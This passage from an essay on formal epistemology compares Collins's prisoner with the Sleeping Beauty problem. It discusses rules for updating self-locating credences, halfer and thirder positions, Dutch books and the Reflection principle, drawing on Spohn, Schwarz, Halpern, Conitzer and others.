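Collins's prisoner knows that his clocks run at the right rate, so between readings of 10:30 and 11:30 he is certain that exactly one hour has passed. The two steps change his credences as follows:

| | Now 10:30 PM | Now 11:30 PM | Now 12:30 AM | Heads |
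|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock A shows 10:30, light on | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| After shifting by one hour | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After seeing that the light is on | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The shift lowers his credence in "it is now 10:30 PM" to 0 and doesn't change his credence about the coin. Spohn proves that a shift never changes credences in uncentred propositions, because it moves the probability of each world to a later time in the same world, so each world's total probability stays the same. He notes that this confirms Bradley's view.

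If the prisoner kept his eyes shut all night, then, his credence in heads would stay at 1/2 however late he thought it was. If he looks, a lit bulb gives him no evidence about the coin when clock A shows 10:30 and a good deal when the clock shows 11:30. The bulb looks the same both times because, as Schwarz explains in a post from January 2026, the cells in the eye that detect light produce the same output whenever and wherever the same light strikes them. The prisoner sees only that the light is on now, and he needs his opinion about the time to work out what that implies about the coin.

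Spohn was not the first to combine the steps in this order. He credits Schulz, who proposed the same procedure in 2010 under the name Continuous Conditionalization. Schwarz, in *Changing minds in a changing world*, combines conditionalizing with a shift to the next moment at which information arrives. In symbols,

P₂(A) = P₁(+A | +E),

where +A means that A will be true at that next moment. Your new credence in A, on learning E, should be your old credence that A was about to be true, given that E was. If the prisoner's next look after 10:30 comes when clock A shows 11:30, his new credence in heads is his old credence in heads given that the light would then be on, which is 1/3.

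### Waking from a coma

The rules agree about Collins's prisoner, but they can disagree when someone's sense of time conflicts with what he knew beforehand. In *Belief update*, Schwarz divides them into "pulling" and "pushing" accounts. On a pulling account, such as Spohn's, you estimate at the later time how far to move your old credences forward, perhaps using an inner sense of time. On a pushing account, such as Schwarz's, your earlier opinions about what would happen next determine the shift, and the feeling that a lot of time has passed is one more piece of evidence to conditionalize on.

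Schwarz's counterexample to pulling accounts involves a patient whose doctors are about to put him into a coma. He is 90 percent confident that they will wake him after a week and 10 percent confident that they will wake him after a day. He knows that either way he will wake up feeling as if only a day or two had passed, so he should ignore that feeling and remain 90 percent confident that he has slept for a week.

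A pulling account gives a very different answer. Suppose his sense of time gives him credence 0.9 that a day has passed and only 0.01 that a week has. The combination "a week's coma, and a week has passed" then gets 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, while "a day's coma, and a day has passed" gets 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. His having just woken up rules out the other combinations, so when he conditionalizes on it, he becomes about 91 percent confident that the coma lasted a day.

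A better sense of time wouldn't help him. Suppose it matched his earlier opinion exactly, giving 0.9 to a week and 0.1 to a day. The two products would be 0.81 and 0.01, and he would end up almost 99 percent confident of a week because he had in effect counted the same opinion twice. The error comes from assuming that the interval he has to shift by is independent of which world he is in. Spohn makes a similar assumption, that the new uncertainty about the interval is independent of the old uncertainty about the time, and admits that he has little to offer in its defence.

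Neither prisoner is in the patient's position. An hour passes between two readings of clock A in all four worlds, and the clockless prisoner has no reason to expect the evening to go faster after heads than after tails. The objection therefore doesn't undermine Spohn's figure of 3/5, even if his rule needs repair.

### A new reasoner at every moment

All of these rules connect what you believe now with what you believed before. *Person moments make sense of anthropics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses no special rule to connect them. It accepts that credences should shift and spread as Arntzenius describes, but treats both changes as conditionalization by a series of momentary agents. The prisoner at a reading of 11:30 is one such agent and the prisoner at 10:30 is another. The later one knows that he comes an hour after the earlier one, and he updates on that as he would on any other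 information. He never believed "it is now 10:30 or 11:30 PM", so he doesn't have to abandon that belief.

This works, but it changes what conditionalization is. The rule that Arntzenius criticises relates a person's new credences to his old ones. Each momentary agent instead starts from a prior, the credences it would have before taking any evidence into account, and conditionalizes it on everything it knows. The post leaves open what that prior should be. For Collins's prisoner the choice of prior hardly matters, because only one moment in each of W1, W3 and W4 fits what he sees, and he can give those moments the credences he gave the worlds.

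It matters much more when people have duplicates. In the post's example of spreading, someone in Fairfax knows that tomorrow a perfect replica of his brain will be in a vat in Canberra, with the experience of being in Fairfax. According to the post, he should then divide his credence between the two places. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, considers a similar case and says that the person should stay confident that he is the original. Schwarz's principle is that you should not revise a belief in response to information that you rationally regarded as irrelevant to it beforehand, and the replica's existence never seemed a reason to doubt that you once went to school.

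Schwarz supports this with a Dutch book, in a version where the replica has a body and surroundings as well as a brain. On Monday you pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if you ever went to school. By Saturday the replica exists, and you sell the ticket back for 60 cents because you now think you might be the replica. The bookie needs no information that you lack, so this loss is harder to excuse than the one Collins's prisoner suffers against a bookie who secretly knows the time.

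Collins's prisoner follows Schwarz's principle throughout. He never thought that the light being on at a reading of 10:30 had any bearing on the coin, and seeing it on then doesn't change his credence in heads. He did think that the light being on at a reading of 11:30 had a bearing on the coin.

The debate is now less about the details of the shift than about whether there should be such rules at all. In *Dynamic rationality*, Schwarz recalls that he and Meacham arrived at the same replacement for conditionalization, and that he showed it to have the old rule's traditional virtues. Under the usual idealised conditions, only people who follow it maximise the expected accuracy of their beliefs, and only they are safe from Dutch books over time. He doesn't think they have convinced anyone. Most philosophers he has talked to hold that rational beliefs depend on present evidence alone, and that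 past beliefs matter only as part of that evidence.

That view almost works for Collins's prisoner. As long as the light is on, he can work out all his credences just by looking at it and at clock A. But if clock A shows 12:30 and the cell is dark, the coin certainly landed heads, and he knows which clock is right only if he remembers whether clock A showed 11:00 or 12:00 when the light went out.

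## Comparing the prisoner with Sleeping Beauty

Sleeping Beauty, a much better-known puzzle, follows Collins's prisoner in Arntzenius's article. Elga introduced it to philosophers in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000). Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her briefly on Monday and, if the coin landed tails, again on Tuesday. Each time, they send her back to sleep with a drug that makes her forget the waking, so she can't tell one waking from another. She knows all this in advance. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

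Elga argues that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3. When she wakes, it is either Monday with heads, Monday with tails or Tuesday with tails. The two tails wakings feel exactly alike and belong to the same possible world, so she should think them equally likely. Elga then supposes that the researchers toss the coin only after the Monday waking, which shouldn't affect Beauty's answer. If she learned that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the coin is fair and has not yet been tossed. Monday with heads must therefore be as likely as Monday with tails, so all three possibilities get 1/3.

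Philosophers who accept this answer are called thirders. Halfers think that her credence should stay at 1/2, because she knew all along that she would wake at least once and has learned nothing new about the coin. David Lewis defended this view against Elga in 2001. Ackermans (2026) says in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* that most published positions are thirder.

Like Collins's prisoner, Beauty starts with a credence of 1/2 in heads and, if the thirders are right, can foresee that it will be lower, at least on average, at a particular later time. Neither will have forgotten anything by then, since Beauty takes the drug only after the Monday waking. Arntzenius uses both cases against Reflection, but he attributes the prisoner's change in credence to a mere shift in his beliefs about the time, and Beauty's to a spread in hers. On Sunday she is certain what day it is, but on waking she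 has to divide her credence between Monday and Tuesday, since her memories would be the same on either day.

They also differ in what they learn. By "new information" Elga means evidence that rules out a possible world. The prisoner gets some when the light stays on at a clock reading of 11:00, which rules out W2. Beauty gets none, because she wakes in both worlds. Elga thinks her credence changes because the day has become relevant to whether the coin landed heads. Her credence in heads is 1/2 given that it is Monday and 0 given that it is Tuesday, so her overall credence has to lie between the two.

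### Counting worlds and counting moments

Halpern's model makes the comparison more exact. A run is one possible complete history, a point is a moment in a run, and an information set contains all the points that an agent can't tell apart. A system is synchronous if the agent always knows what time it is, so that all the points in an information set have the same time. An agent has perfect recall if her present state preserves everything she has been through.

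Beauty's problem has a heads run and a tails run. Her information set on waking contains one point in the heads run and two in the tails run. Halpern argues that the drug is not essential, and gives another example with the same structure. A woman knows that someone has just tossed a coin. The experimenters will announce the end of the experiment after one round if the coin landed heads and after two if it landed tails, but she has no sense of time passing. She can't tell the three moments apart, even though she forgets nothing. Halpern calls this kind of ignorance asynchrony and says it causes both Beauty's problem and the prisoner's.

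There are at least two ways to assign probabilities in an asynchronous system. Halpern and Mark Tuttle had earlier proposed conditionalizing on the runs that pass through the information set. Points in the set that lie on the same run share its probability, so Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2. The thirder's method gives every point the full probability of its run, then scales the numbers down to add up to 1. Each of her three points then gets probability 1/3.

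Halpern proves that the two methods agree exactly when every run with positive probability that passes through the information set has the same number of points in that set. The prisoner's case meets this condition all night, since he can never confuse two moments from the same world. Both methods therefore give him the credences already worked out, and halfers and thirders have no reason to disagree about him.

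Suppose 400 prisoners go through the same evening. When clock A shows 11:30, about 300 of them still have the light on, and for about 100 of those the coin landed heads. Counting prisoners gives the same proportion as counting moments. But if 400 Beauties go through their experiment, there will be about 200 wakings after heads and 400 after tails. Only about a third of the wakings follow heads, although the coin lands heads in about half of the experiments.

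Bets on the coin have the same ambiguity. Halpern describes a Dutch book against halfers, due to Christopher Hitchcock. On Sunday Beauty pays $15 for a ticket that pays $30 on tails, and at each waking she pays $10 for one that pays $20 on heads. She loses $5 however the coin lands, because after tails she buys the losing ticket twice. Halpern answers with a Dutch book against thirders in which the bets made on waking count only once per experiment. In the prisoner's case, a bet offered at a given clock reading can come up only once, so it doesn't matter whether we count every bet or only one per experiment.

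### Looking for a moment that helps Beauty

Halpern tests a weaker form of Reflection, which requires only that your present credence lie within the range of credences you might have later. He proves that agents with perfect recall satisfy it if they use the halfer's method, whether or not they know the time. The prisoner only just satisfies it at 11:30 PM, because his starting credence of 1/2 is at the top of the range from 1/3 to 1/2.

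Halpern admits that this looks strange, but explains that the weights are not the chances of getting each piece of evidence. The prisoner is certain to see the clocks reading 10:30 and 11:30 with the light on at some point in the evening, though not necessarily at 11:30 PM. The explanation is good, but the principle is still very permissive, because a prisoner who began the evening with a credence of 5/12 in heads would also have satisfied it.

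A thirder Beauty fails even this test, because on Monday her credence will be 1/3 whatever happens. Halpern notes that she also violates Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, under which, if you will have a certain credence no matter what you learn, you should have it already. He counts this in favour of the halfer's method.

Halpern also retells the prisoner's story to remove the difficulty. In his version, clock A is right, and after heads the light goes out when the jailer's clock shows midnight. The prisoner knows that the jailer's clock agrees with either A or B, but not which one. He sees the same things and has the same credences as before, but now he always knows the time, and Reflection holds at 11:30.

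Beauty's case can't be retold this way. The prisoner's retelling assigns the same time to all the moments he can't tell apart, which is possible because no two of them are in the same world. But Beauty's two wakings after tails are in the same world, one after the other, so they can't both be assigned the same time.

Leaving dates out of Reflection doesn't help Beauty either. *Avoiding Certain Frustration, Reflection, and the Cable Guy Paradox* defends the view that principles like Reflection need not mention particular times, as long as they mention particular degrees of belief. Suppose the prisoner learns at the start that his credence in heads will be 1/3 at *some* time that night. That is true in W1, W3 and W4, and only W1 is a heads world, so his credence in heads should now be 1/3, as a dateless form of Reflection requires. The principle also holds for 0, 1/2 and 1, the other values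 his credence might take. A thirder Beauty is already certain that her credence will be 1/3 at some time, so being told this gives her no information, and her credence on Sunday remains 1/2.

Collins's prisoner therefore gives thirders only limited help. The example shows that a foreseeable fall in credence need not be a mistake, so halfers can't just assume that Beauty's would be. But the prisoner can foresee his lower credence only for a time that is not a stopping time for him. Halpern, who credits Schervish and colleagues with essentially the same point, says that the prisoner should trust all the later beliefs that he is aware of having. Beauty, however, knows at every waking that her credence is 1/3.

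### Making Beauty more like the prisoner

Thirders can object that this test considers Beauty's credence only when she is awake. Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, supposes that she could notice in her sleep on Tuesday that nobody had woken her, which would make her certain of heads. Since she can't tell Monday from Tuesday, Conitzer thinks it illegitimate to judge her by Monday alone, and he doubts that she violates any version of Reflection worth keeping. If you check her on one of the two days at random, there is a 3/4 chance that she is awake with a credence of 1/3 in heads and a 1/4 chance that she is asleep and, on this supposition, certain of heads. Her expected credence is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2. The same sum gives the prisoner's expected credence at a clock reading of 11:30.

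The parallel goes further. Milano, in *Bayesian Beauty*, adds "Tuesday after heads" to Beauty's three possibilities and lets α be the probability that it is Monday, given heads. Waking rules out the added possibility, so by conditionalization her credence in heads becomes

α / (1 + α).

This is the formula for the prisoner's credence when the clock reads 11:00, (1 − q)/(2 − q), with α in place of 1 − q. "Tuesday after heads" corresponds to W2, and waking to seeing that the light is still on. Milano sets α at 1/2 and gets 1/3. Lewis's answer of 1/2 requires α = 1, which would make Beauty like a prisoner who had no doubts about clock A.

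It is hard to explain where α comes from. The prisoner has a definite credence in clock B from the start of the evening. But on Sunday Beauty is certain that it is neither Monday nor Tuesday, and by the time she is unsure of the day, she already knows that she is awake. Milano replies that Beauty's prior credences can be conditional on a time. Someone packing for Vienna can have an opinion about how cold it will be on the day she visits, even though she can't yet observe that it is cold "today". That explains how Beauty can have an opinion on Sunday about whether she will be awake on Tuesday, but it doesn't determine how likely it is to *be* Tuesday. For that, Milano relies on a principle of indifference between the days, and concludes that thirders and halfers disagree only about priors.

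Ackermans imagines a Beauty who does have such credences at a particular time. Early on Monday and again early on Tuesday, she dreams, knowing that she is dreaming but not what day it is. She has learned nothing about the coin, so her credence in heads is still 1/2, and she must assign part of it to "Tuesday after heads". If she assigns x to "Monday after heads", her credence in heads on waking becomes x/(x + 1/2), which is below 1/2 whenever x is. If she thinks the two days equally likely and independent of the coin, x is 1/4 and her credence on waking is 1/3.

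This dreamer is very like the prisoner. She gives each of four possibilities a credence of 1/4, and her evidence then rules out one of the two in which the coin landed heads. A halfer can still insist that a Beauty who doesn't dream is different. Ackermans replies that the dream gives Beauty no evidence about the coin, so a halfer who insists on this must deny, as some philosophers do, that evidence alone determines what it is rational to believe. Even with the dream, Beauty differs from the prisoner in that she loses track of the day between Sunday and the dream, whereas the prisoner's uncertainty about the time never spreads.

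### Halfers and Reflection

Bradley accepts that the prisoner should come to favour tails but thinks that Beauty should keep her credence in heads at 1/2. He explains the distinction with a case from Michael Titelbaum, in which a soldier knows that an enemy barrage will stop at midday. When the soldier's watch shows midday, he learns both the time and that he has survived until then, which he had not been sure of. Similarly, the prisoner was not sure that the light would still be on when clock A reached 11:00. Beauty, however, was certain that she would wake, so on Bradley's view she gains only a self-locating belief of a kind that should not affect her credence in heads.

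But halfers have trouble with Reflection too. Lewis thought that Beauty should conditionalize if the researchers told her that it was Monday. That would rule out "Tuesday after tails" and raise her credence in heads from 1/2 to 2/3. Conitzer points out that if they always tell her on Monday, she can be certain on Sunday that her credence will rise to 2/3. When it does, she will know what day it is, so she can't explain the change as the prisoner can, by not knowing what time it is.

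Kai Draper and Joel Pust constructed a simple Dutch book against her. On Sunday she might sell a ticket that pays 1 on heads for 1/2, then buy it back on Monday for 2/3. She loses 1/6 however the coin landed, and unlike the prisoner's bookie, hers doesn't need to keep the time secret.

Other halfers avoid this by keeping her credence at 1/2 even when she learns that it is Monday. Some follow what Briggs calls the Halfer Rule, which amounts to the first step of Indirect Conditionalisation. For credences in worlds, this is also Halpern and Tuttle's method. Conitzer's counterexample uses two fair coins. The researchers wake Beauty on both days however the coins land, and show her one coin on Monday and the other on Tuesday. She can't tell the coins apart, and on Tuesday she doesn't remember Monday.

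If she sees heads, her credence that the two coins landed the same way should surely still be 1/2. But the Halfer Rule excludes only the world with two tails. The coins match in one of the three equally likely worlds that remain, so her credence falls to 1/3. It would also have fallen to 1/3 if she had seen tails, so she can predict the change before she looks. If the researchers then tell her what day it is, her credence goes back to 1/2, although she hasn't slept or forgotten anything in between. The thirder's method gives 1/2 throughout. *A challenge for halfers* makes a similar objection about a Beauty who knows that she will have reason to lower her credence in heads as soon as she opens her eyes.

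The two-coin case is consistent with Halpern's theorem about the halfer's method because the theorem assumes perfect recall. With perfect recall, any two sets of worlds that an agent might consider possible at a given time either don't overlap or lie one inside the other. The prisoner's sets at 11:30 PM fit this pattern, since W1, W3 and W4 are among the four worlds he would otherwise consider possible. The sets for Conitzer's Beauty overlap, but neither contains the other. She considers both mixed outcomes possible whichever side she sees, but considers two heads possible only if she sees heads, and two tails only if she sees tails. Halpern plays down the role of forgetting in the original problem, but it matters a good deal in the two-coin case.
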